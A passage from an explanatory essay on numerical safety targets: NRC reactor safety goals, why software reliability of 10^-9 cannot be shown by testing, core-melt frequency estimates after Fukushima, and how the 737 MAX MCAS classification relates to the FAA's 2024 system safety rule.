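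Apostolakis and Kaplan described this error in 1981. To avoid it in a Monte Carlo calculation, an analyst draws one failure rate in each run and uses it for both pumps. Drawing a separate rate for each pump treats them as if they came from unrelated manufacturers. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an owner must account for this effect or show that it is unimportant. Someone who interprets a failure rate purely as a physical property of each pump may overlook it, because the two pumps are connected only through the analyst's knowledge. That connection affects the mean that the NRC compares with its threshold.

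### Proposals to revise the goals, 1998 to 2001

By 1998 the staff's practice had moved away from the 1986 policy statement. In his paper that year, Callan, the NRC's executive director, recommended changing the statement to recognise the use of the goals for individual plants, explain the treatment of uncertainty, and drop the guideline of 10^-6 for a large release. He saw no urgent safety reason to make these changes and proposed waiting a year to study several larger ones.

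One of these would have made the core damage figure of 10^-4 a fundamental goal, equal to the health objectives. The advisory committee wanted this because a plant might meet the health objectives with a core damage frequency above 10^-3. A hundred such plants would have a core damage accident about every ten years, even if the accidents killed almost nobody. Shirley Ann Jackson, who chaired the Commission, saw arguments on both sides. The agency already treated 10^-4 as a fundamental goal in practice, but several operating plants exceeded it by their owners' estimates, and the goal was difficult to justify in terms of harm to society.

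The staff also considered a goal for limiting land contamination, a major consequence of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Another proposal concerned short periods of high risk, such as when a shut-down reactor has little water in its cooling pipes. The advisory committee gave the example of a core damage frequency of 10^-2 per reactor-year lasting one day. That day adds a core damage probability of 2.7 × 10^-5, over a quarter of what a plant at 10^-4 per reactor-year accumulates in a year, but it does not stand out in an annual average.

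The existing cancer objective also took no account of how many people lived near a plant. It limits the average risk to one person within 10 miles. That risk may be the same whether a thousand or a million people live there, although the expected number of deaths would be a thousand times greater among the million. In its cost-benefit analyses, the staff added up the risk to everyone within 50 miles.

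Travers brought the commissioners a modified statement in 2001, but they never adopted one. The Commission stopped work on defining a large release in 1993, but in its 2025 history the NRC still describes the large-release guideline as part of the policy.

### Advanced reactors and Part 53

Core damage frequency is hard to apply to some newer designs. In certain molten-salt reactors, the fuel is already liquid, so melting is no sign of an accident. For reactors not cooled by ordinary water, the industry developed a frequency-consequence target, which the NRC endorsed in 2020. An applicant plots each type of accident by its frequency and by the radiation dose that a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. Three points on the target line are:

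| Frequency per plant-year | Dose at the site boundary | Frequency × dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 1 rem | 10^-2 rem per year |
| 10^-4 | 25 rem | 2.5 × 10^-3 rem per year |
| 5 × 10^-7 | 750 rem | 4 × 10^-4 rem per year |

The last column falls as accidents become more severe, so the target is stricter on large accidents, as Farmer's curve was in 1967. The industry did not intend the line to separate acceptable plants from unacceptable ones. An applicant also adds up the risks from all the accidents and compares the total with the health objectives, since a plant with many types of accident just below the line could still have a high total risk.

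In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write new licensing rules for advanced reactors by the end of 2027. In a 2023 draft of these rules, known as Part 53, the staff turned the two health objectives into criteria that a plant had to meet. This would have made a calculated probability legally binding, which the Commission had refused to do in 1990. Under the version the NRC proposed in October 2024, each applicant would instead choose an overall measure of risk and a level to meet, subject to the agency's approval. This suits unusual designs but makes plants harder to compare.

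A change in radiation science could change how plants compare with the health objectives without any change to the goals. The NRC estimates cancer deaths by assuming that any dose adds risk in proportion to its size. In 1995 a commenter asked the NRC to abandon this assumption, and the agency declined, citing international and American scientific bodies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider it. If the agency decided that small doses were harmless, the calculated cancer risk around every plant would fall, even though accidents would be just as likely.

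### Two levels in Britain

The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses pairs of figures like those the NRC's advisory committee proposed in 1980. For accidents, its inspectors use these:

| Risk per year | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person outside the site | 10^-4 | 10^-6 |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 10^-5 | 10^-7 |

Neither level is a legal limit. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever the calculated figure. The regulator expects a new plant to be at least below the upper level. Between the two levels, an operator must be able to show that further improvements would cost far more than they were worth. Below the lower level, inspectors need not press for more, but the operator must still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. An American owner, by contrast,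 can use a low core damage frequency to argue for relaxing a requirement.

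## What testing and accident records can show about rare failures, since 1993

If a system's true failure rate is f per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(-fT), which drops to 5 percent when f × T reaches 3. A run of T hours without failure therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/T. To support a rate of 10^-9 per hour in this way, a manufacturer would need 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 × 10^9 hours.

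A large fleet flies enough hours to test some of aviation's failure targets but not others. The Boeing 787 fleet that Ladkin counted would fly about 3.3 million hours a year. Nine years without a catastrophic system failure would support the old British limit of 10^-7 per flight hour for all such failures combined. Supporting the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour for a single failure condition would take 900 years without that failure, but the regulator has to decide whether to approve the aircraft before its first passenger flight.

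Analysts avoid this difficulty for equipment by combining the failure rates of its parts. Two 1993 papers explained why this does not work for software.

### Why nobody can test software to 10^-9

Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and its answer to a given input is either right or wrong. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explained that software can still have a failure rate because an aircraft feeds a program varying inputs, some of which trigger a fault. The paper considered a system with a 10^-9 probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, or 10^-10 per hour. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers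 could rarely afford more than ten copies.

The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs as well as the hours. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so the probability that any one input causes a failure can be no more than 2.8 × 10^-15. If a program acts on one input a month, and a tester can run each case in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Few control systems act that rarely, but a reactor's shutdown system comes closer because it has to act only when something else goes wrong. Engineers state its target as a probability of failure per demand, and 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a figure of 10^-4.

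Butler and Finelli estimated how long testers would need to find and repair enough faults to reach the required failure rate. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. The program would need 23 repairs to reach the required rate, and the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the experiment's six programs, the estimated wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

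Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In tests of one command and control system, the ratio of total running time to the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130.

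### Several versions of one program

Redundant channels that all run the same program do not protect against a software fault, because every copy contains the fault. Some designers have therefore had separate teams write different versions from the same specification, with the system voting on their outputs.

If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together in about 3 of every 10^12 runs, or about 10^-8 per hour at one run a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the versions are not independent, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10^-2 per hour. Finding the actual rate requires measuring joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

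In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, their joint failure rate would be roughly 10^-10 per hour. If the true joint rate were 10^-7, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers would probably conclude that the versions failed independently.

Evidence from less reliable programs suggests that different versions of a program do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicted. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one input in a thousand is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others, then each version fails once in 10,000 inputs. A given pair fails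 together once in 100,000, a thousand times more often than the product of the two rates. Multiplying the rates is the same error as multiplying the mean failure rates of two identical pumps when that model of pump may have an unknown defect. Here the hard inputs take the place of the defect.

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could refute a model of joint failures but never confirm one at the reliability aircraft need. Regulators could relax the requirement or stop trying to measure compliance, but Butler and Finelli found neither option appealing.

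### What a perfect record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident an observer should be in a program that has never failed. They started with someone who considers every failure rate equally likely. After T hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is

T ÷ (T + t)

The chance that a system will run for as long again without failure is therefore one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next ten is about one in 100. An observer would need to see 10^9 failure-free hours to have even odds of 10^9 more. With the Jeffreys prior instead, the observer gets even odds of a further failure-free period three times as long as the one already seen, but this does little to close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours that can be observed and the hours needed.

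An observer may have good reasons to trust the program before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who sees only 1,000 hours of testing and wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have given the program a 46 percent chance of doing so before the test. The test raised that chance to only 50 percent, so nearly all the confidence came from the observer's starting belief.

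The usual evidence that failures will be rare is weaker for software than for structures. An engineer can load a beam well beyond what it will carry in service and infer that it is safe at smaller loads, but a program that handles a million inputs correctly may fail on the next one, even if that input is not extreme.

A development method's good record is also limited evidence that the next program will be reliable. If a method has produced n successes in n projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. This estimate is generous because it assumes that each successful program really reached the required reliability, which hardly anyone has confirmed. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but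 the description may be wrong about the aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accepted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, doubts about the test itself mattered more, such as whether testers could reliably recognise a wrong answer. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could claim for software, although others had credited them with limits of 10^-4 or 10^-5. The claim engineers can support depends on the system and the evidence.

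If they rewrote the paper, they said, they would put more emphasis on confidence, including the probability that a program is perfect. Good practice aims to remove every fault, so following it is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a small failure rate. Suppose engineers are justifiably 95 percent sure that a program contains no dangerous fault. Its chance of running for an aircraft type's whole life of 10^8 hours without a dangerous failure is then at least 95 percent, compared with 90 percent for a program known to fail at exactly 10^-9 per hour. Fairly modest confidence that a program is perfect can thus give as much assurance over the life of a fleet as a failure rate too low to measure. In the other 5 percent of cases the program may fail often, but ordinary testing is good at finding such programs.

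### Aviation grades the work instead

Aviation certification set no failure probability for software. Its main software standard, DO-178, comes from the American body RTCA and its European counterpart. The committee behind it examined methods for estimating how likely errors were to remain after checking, and found that they "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later text said the same about methods that predict reliability from measurements made during development.

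DO-178 instead requires more careful work where an error could do more harm:

| Software level | Worst result of an error | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition must be able to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | No requirement for code coverage |
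| E | No effect on safety | DO-178 does not apply |

If a program allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the wheels are turning, testers at Level A would run it with both conditions true, and then with each one false in turn. Developers must also trace the code to written requirements, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

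None of these steps gives a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the position as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting some other, insufficient method because nobody can demonstrate that probability. Some readers called this a caricature. Others cited the paper in defence of DO-178, reasoning that if nobody could demonstrate 10^-9, the committee was right not to ask for it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected this use of their work. They thought there was little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices helped, and that certification without numbers gave the industry little incentive to collect it.

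IEC 61508, a separate standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to show this way. Littlewood and Strigini found no agreement among the standard's users about what reliability a developer could claim after following it.

Under DO-178, the analyst's fault tree includes failure rates for computers, sensors and power supplies but none for software errors, so a calculated probability of 10^-9 per flight hour assumes that the software is correct. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a Level A program contains a fault that would cause a catastrophe once every ten million hours on average. That possibility adds 10^-9 per hour to the expected rate, which equals the entire limit for the failure condition, but the calculation omits it.

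The omission is hard to reconcile with the target's derivation, which started from accidents of all causes, including design errors. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that if 10^-9 comes from an analysis of risk, it has to cover design faults too.

Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, reported that the British aviation regulator's head of avionics had conceded that nobody could fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner that pilots control through computers. The FAA also does not use probabilities for some equipment that contains no software, such as escape slides. It cannot estimate the chances of all the situations in which people might have to evacuate an aircraft, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

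In draft guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, British nuclear inspectors did not let plants assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate equipment. Requirements for whole protection systems have nevertheless become stricter. The system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, and the one proposed for a later British design needed 10^-9. Testing alone would require 30 million failure-free demands to support the first figure and three billion to support the second.

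### Counting melted cores

Airliners fly enough hours that their accident records can later be used to check the reliability calculated for them. Downer (2016), a sociologist, argued in *The Aviation Paradox* that calculation cannot in principle predict a new airliner's reliability, but that the predictions have worked in practice because of methods peculiar to aviation. He did not think nuclear engineers could rely on the same methods. Nuclear engineers also have far less operating experience to draw on. Confirming the NRC's figure of 10^-4 per reactor-year would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage.

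The world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years when the tsunami of March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. At about 450 more a year, the total is now around 21,000. In that time five large commercial reactors have had core melts: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima. The rate depends on how one counts them:

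| What counts | Events | Rate by 2011 | Rate by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each melted core | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Chernobyl and the three Fukushima cores | 4 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Each accident, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima as one each | 2 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 10,500 |

(The last row leaves out the Chernobyl accident but keeps the operating years of reactors of that type, so it makes the rate slightly too low.)

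Fukushima should count as three events in an estimate of how many cores will melt, but as one in an estimate of how often accidents will happen. It should also count as one in a statistical test that assumes independent events, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors. If every reactor had an accident rate of exactly 10^-4 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would be 18 percent, so the record up to 2011, counting Fukushima once, would be unremarkable. If an analyst wrongly treated the five melted cores as independent, the chance of so many would be under 2 percent, and the same record would seem to refute the 10^-4 figure.

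### Estimates after Fukushima

Published estimates differ largely because analysts counted different things. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, counted Chernobyl and the three Fukushima cores. Its rate, 1 in 3,625 reactor-years, was 275 times an estimate from 1990. Rose and Sweeting (2016) found 1 core melt in 3,704 reactor-years and concluded that the world could have more than one such accident within ten years. Nobody has reported a core melt since, but that is only weak evidence against their estimate, because at their rate there was about a 30 percent chance of a decade without one.

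A much higher estimate has been a worse forecast for the present fleet. Fuller Treacy Money's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* describes a count that included early and experimental reactors, such as one near Los Angeles in the 1950s. It gave one core-damage accident in 1,309 reactor-years, or about one every three years for the 439 reactors then operating. At that rate, the chance of no accident in the 15 years after Fukushima would be less than 1 percent. The count may still be a fair description of the past.

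Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts and calculates a simple average of one per 1,900 reactor-years. It then gives the usual objections to forecasting from such an average, arguing that the present risk is significantly lower because most of the accidents happened early, many of them in research reactors, and because the industry has learned from them.

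It is hard to show that learning has lowered the rate of nuclear accidents. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. They relied on lists compiled by a newspaper and by an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no public one. Large commercial accidents are too few to show whether the rate has fallen. Chernobyl came after roughly 4,000 reactor-years, so two of the three accidents fell in the first fifth of the industry's experience to date. If the rate had never changed, there would still be about a 10 percent chance of at least two falling so early.

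Counting smaller accidents gives researchers more data. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich ranked more than 200 nuclear accidents by cost and estimated that one on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima was more likely than not to happen once or twice a century. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that accidents became much less frequent after Chernobyl and that their frequency has been roughly constant since.

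Predicting large accidents from small ones requires an assumption about how the two are related, and the largest accidents did not fit the pattern of the rest, so the forecasts are unstable. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) gives a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima in 60 to 150 years. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports a 50 percent chance within 50 years and quotes the researchers' warning of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

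### Whether an accident can refute the calculation

Three years before Chernobyl, the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the design of that type of reactor made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island practically impossible. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asked why such failures do so little harm to the credibility of nuclear risk assessment. He found four ways in which people separated the Fukushima accident from the calculations:

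- The assessment did not fail, because the tsunami was larger than the plant's designers had to consider.
- The failure is irrelevant elsewhere, because the plant was old or Japanese regulation was unusually weak.
- The calculation was sound, but people broke the rules it assumed.
- The assessment was wrong, but experts have since corrected it.

Downer granted that each of these explanations contains some truth, and that scientists are often right to keep a theory after an apparent refutation. An amateur who finds that water boils at 98 degrees should suspect the thermometer. But he objected that people use these explanations after every accident, so no accident ever counts against the method. He thought that choosing how high a flood to plan for was part of the assessment, so a higher flood meant the assessment had failed. He also thought that analysts who assume operators will follow the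 rules make a mistake comparable to miscalculating the frequency of earthquakes.

Many engineers would argue that a probabilistic risk assessment estimates the risk of a particular plant, and that they revise it when they learn something new. The NRC's study of five American plants gives the first point some support. Its highest mean core damage frequency was 85 times the lowest, so an accident at one plant is weak evidence about the figure for a very different one.

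But Fukushima's reactors were an American design, and Downer noted that 23 reactors in the United States still used it. One of them was at Peach Bottom, where the NRC's study had calculated a mean of 4.5 × 10^-6 per reactor-year. Fukushima does not contradict that figure, which covered only accidents that start inside the plant, but it does show how misleading the figure is as an estimate of the plant's total risk.

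After the accident, the NRC found that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and it began to revise its treatment of floods. These corrections probably improve the next estimate, but Downer argued that nobody can tell by how much, because the next accident may come from something analysts have still left out. Error margins do not cover such omissions, because analysts base them on the uncertainties they know about.

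Accidents can refute the estimates collectively, even if each plant's analyst can explain away an accident there. Downer cites a widely used figure of one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years. If that had been the average for the world's fleet, the chance of three or more severe accidents in the 14,500 reactor-years up to 2011 would have been about 1 in 2,200. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), a shorter version of Downer's argument, is therefore right that accidents have been far more frequent than such figures implied. The same test does not refute the NRC's figure of 10^-4 per reactor-year.

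A fairer test would add up the estimates analysts made for every plant before each accident and compare the total with what happened. That would give PRA something like the record the Lewis Committee admired in racing odds. Nobody can do this for the whole period, because many reactors had no published PRA when these accidents occurred. It would also require analysts to keep their old figures when they revise them.

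## The 737 MAX and the FAA's 2024 rule on system safety

An accident can also show that an analyst used the wrong target. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Both crashes killed everyone aboard.

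In both accidents an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down against the pilots' wishes. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. The FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the aircraft put the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues. Others included MCAS's ability to reset and repeat its command, and how far it could move the stabiliser.

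### Severity came before the number

An applicant for certification first lists the failure conditions and judges how severe the effects of each would be, then looks up the highest probability allowed for that class. In its circular, the FAA calls the classification "necessarily qualitative". A mistake in classification sets the wrong target, and a careful calculation afterwards will not correct it.

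Published accounts generally give "major" as Boeing's class for unintended MCAS activation in normal flight. The difference between that class and the one the accidents pointed to is large:

| | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability per flight hour | On the order of 10^-5 or less | On the order of 10^-9 or less |
| May a single failure cause it? | Yes | No |
| Analysis the FAA now expects | Often a review of the design and the service record of similar equipment | Usually a detailed analysis, partly with numbers |
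| Software level | C | A |

Boeing's classification of the condition, shown in the second row, mattered most. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out a design that one faulty sensor could activate, however reliable the sensor. Under the lower classification Boeing used, a sensor that sent false readings less than once in 100,000 hours could be good enough.

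### What the assumption about pilots was worth

Boeing judged the effects mild because it expected the pilots to step in. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that, according to an official of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately notice the unwanted movement and counter it, then use an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator that pushed the nose down by 2.5 degrees, but the NTSB's investigators found that its assumptions did not reflect the kind of failure that later occurred.

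While the nose kept dropping, the accident crews also had to deal with what NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, called "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". The NTSB was concerned that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard assessments, and it made seven recommendations to the FAA in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It also criticised the FAA, writing in its letter to the agency that the assumptions about pilot response in the FAA's own guidance were inadequate (NTSB, 2019). It left the analysis of what these pilots did to the accident investigations.

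Boeing's classification depended heavily on the pilots' response. If unintended activation occurs at 10^-5 per flight hour, the limit for a major condition, and an accident follows whenever the crew fails to respond correctly, crews can fail no more than once in 10,000 activations for the accident rate to stay within 10^-9, the limit for a catastrophic condition. If one crew in a hundred fails, the accident rate is 10^-7, a hundred times that limit. With that failure rate, a fleet of 350 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have about ten activations a year and an accident about every ten years.

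By choosing the lower class, Boeing relied on crews responding correctly at least 99.99 percent of the time. Nobody could have established this in a simulator, because it would take about 30,000 consecutive correct responses to support the figure with 95 percent confidence. The FAA doesn't ask for such a figure, since it leaves crew errors out of the calculation. The analysis included a failure rate for the sensor, which engineers could estimate fairly well, but no error rate for the pilots, on whom the result mostly depended.

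Other reviewers thought the FAA had been badly placed to catch the mistake. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, criticised the certification documents for not evaluating MCAS as one complete function. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* described the FAA's oversight of MCAS as fragmented, and said that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS and had planned to downplay the function.

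### A forecast of accidents

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA used a forecast of fleet accidents to decide whether the MAX could keep flying while Boeing redesigned MCAS. Such a forecast multiplies the hours the fleet will fly by the rate of the triggering failure and by the chance that the failure ends in a fatal accident. The result usually quoted is about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without changes to the aircraft.

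The estimate of 15 accidents is a literal frequency, a count of expected crashes. The FAA does not use 10^-9 as a forecast, but it needed a forecast to decide about aircraft already in service. If the MAX fleet flew 6.6 × 10^8 hours, the figure used earlier for 11,000 Boeing 737s, 15 accidents would mean a rate of 2.3 × 10^-8 per flight hour, 23 times the limit for a single catastrophic condition.

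The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and ordered operators to give pilots further instructions. The forecast can be used to support that decision, because a risk that is intolerable over decades may look small over a few months. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly about 380,000 hours in the 132 days between the two crashes. At the forecast rate, the chance of a second accident in that time was under 1 percent.

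The second accident happened anyway. One event cannot establish the accident rate, but the forecast was probably too low, because the accident would have been about ten times as likely if the true rate had been ten times the forecast. The least reliable part of the forecast was the probability that a crew would fail to recover. Boeing had treated that probability as negligible when it classified the failure, but a frequency forecast needs a number for it, and nobody had measured one.

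### Average risk and the risk on one flight

The FAA's new rule on system safety took effect on 26 September 2024, but most of it predates the MAX. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) traces the rule to working groups of the 1990s and 2000s, the last of which reported in 2010, and to NTSB recommendations made between 1999 and 2014. The European regulator had adopted similar text in January 2020. The rule mainly addresses latent failures, which are faults that nobody detects when they occur.

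Suppose that an aircraft can fly safely with either a main system or a backup, and that losing both is catastrophic. The main system fails at 10^-6 per hour, and the crew notices at once. The backup fails at the same rate but silently, and mechanics check it every 2,000 hours. Just after a check the backup almost certainly works. Just before the next one, the chance that it has failed is 2,000 × 10^-6, or 2 × 10^-3. The average over the whole interval is half that, 10^-3. The average risk of losing both systems is therefore

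10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The design meets the target for a catastrophic condition because its average risk is 10^-9 per flight hour, but hardly any flight has that risk. On about 999 flights in 1,000, the backup works at take-off, so both systems would have to fail on the same flight, and the risk on a two-hour flight is about 2 × 10^-12 per hour. On the remaining flight, the backup has already failed and the risk is 10^-6 per hour, a thousand times the average. If 1,000 such aircraft are in the air, about one has an undetected backup failure.

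These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The average is a frequency across the fleet, while 10^-6 is the propensity of one aircraft in a particular condition. A passenger who knows only the design and the maintenance schedule should put the risk at 10^-9 per hour, and a mechanic who finds that the backup has failed should raise the estimate to 10^-6. The FAA's formula requires averaging over flights, which discards this difference.

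The better argument for limiting hidden failures, even when the average risk meets the target, is that the average depends on the check that finds them. If the failure rates are right, the benefit of a separate limit isn't obvious, because two designs with the same average will cause the same number of accidents and nobody knowingly boards the more dangerous flight. But if the check never detected the fault, the backup on an aircraft with a life of 60,000 hours would be out of action for about 3 percent of its flying time, and the average risk would be about 3 × 10^-8, thirty times the target. A failure that is evident when it happens does not depend on a mechanic to find it. An aircraft with a failed backup is also one failure away from catastrophe, which the ban on single failures is meant to prevent.

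### The limits on hidden failures

The FAA acknowledged that its regulations before 2024 did not stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent, or hidden, failure could combine with one more failure to cause a catastrophe. The rule now requires designers to eliminate, as far as practical, significant latent failures, which are those that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Where this is impractical, they must minimise the time the fault can stay hidden. The requirement does not apply if the system would meet its targets even with the hidden fault present, for example because it has enough other backups.

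For a catastrophic condition that results from just two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must also show that:

1. it is impractical to make the system tolerate more faults;
2. once a hidden failure has occurred, the average probability of catastrophe from any further failures is "remote", which means on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour or less;
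3. the hidden failures that could combine with each further failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

These limits apply in addition to the target of 10^-9. In the example, the risk with a dead backup is 10^-6 per hour, so the design easily meets the second condition but fails the third. In its worked example, the FAA calculates the probability of a hidden failure by multiplying its rate by the full time between checks. Here that gives 2 × 10^-3, twice the limit. Checking every 1,000 hours would reduce it to the limit of 1 in 1,000.

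The first three designs below have the same average risk, and in all four the backup fails silently at 10^-6 per hour:

| Time between checks | Failure rate of main system, per hour | Average risk, per hour | Chance that the backup is dead just before a check | Risk with a dead backup, per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 10^-6 | 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-3 | 10^-6 | Too likely to be dead |
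| 200 hours | 10^-5 | 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-4 | 10^-5 | Acceptable |
| 20 hours | 10^-4 | 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-5 | 10^-4 | Too dangerous when dead |
| 1,000 hours | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-10 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | Acceptable |

A regulator who looked only at averages could not tell the first three apart. The second limit rules out pairing a poor main system with a backup that mechanics check very often, and the third rules out relying on a good main system while the backup goes unchecked.

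The 1 in 1,000 limit is in the regulation itself, while 10^-9 remains advice in the circular. A binding limit of 1 in 1,000 is easier to defend than a binding 10^-9 would be, because mechanics can check it by inspecting a few thousand backups and counting the failures.

In its 2022 proposal, the FAA applied the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover faults that matter only in combination with three or four others. The FAA agreed and moved the general limit to the circular, as one acceptable way to show that the time a fault stays hidden is as short as practical. The FAA also warned in the circular that following the limit could do harm if a check means taking apart complicated equipment beside the runway, because mechanics may introduce more faults than they find. In such cases it prefers a less frequent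 check in a workshop.

The calculated interval between checks can become binding on airlines, because manufacturers must list the necessary checks among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. In the example, the probability calculation would lead to a requirement to inspect the backup every 1,000 hours. The FAA allows small adjustments to the interval because the calculation is uncertain.

The FAA exempted jammed flight controls from the general probability targets because calculating numerical probabilities for jams was not practical. Designers must instead assume that a control jams at any position it normally reaches. With the jam present, any additional failures that could prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less.

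### Whether the new rule would have caught MCAS

A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS, so the limits on hidden failures would not have caught the fault. The ban on single failures would have caught it, but only if Boeing had recognised that the result could be catastrophic. The FAA had previously relied on guidance for that ban. The 2024 rule puts it in the regulation, but it still applies only after the applicant has judged how severe the failure would be.

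The circular has more to offer here, partly because Congress intervened. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 led the FAA to ask applicants for clearer documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them. An applicant who relies on the crew should now verify that:

- the aircraft really gives the indication the analysis assumes;
- pilots will recognise it;
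- they can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time.

The FAA advises applicants to consult pilots and human-factors specialists and to consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all. Crew action may reduce the severity class in some cases, but it should not replace a sound design. If the specialists conclude that the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may still treat a correct crew response as certain.

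The procedure assigns a failure condition to a single class, without accounting for the chance that the choice is wrong. Suppose specialists are 95 percent confident that crews would cope with a failure that occurs at 10^-5 per hour. They class it as major rather than catastrophic, and the design passes. If they are wrong and most crews would crash, the accident rate approaches 10^-5 per hour. The 5 percent chance of being wrong therefore adds about 5 × 10^-7 per hour to the expected accident rate, which is 500 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Asking what happens if the crew does not act partly addresses this, because the applicant must consider the worse outcome before choosing the class.

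In 2014, four years before the Lion Air crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA issue guidance to ensure that applicants identified and justified the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA considers the 2024 circular its response to that recommendation. If an applicant cannot validate a critical assumption, the circular calls for the applicant to use extra caution in the analysis or the design, or to show that the conclusion does not depend on the assumption.

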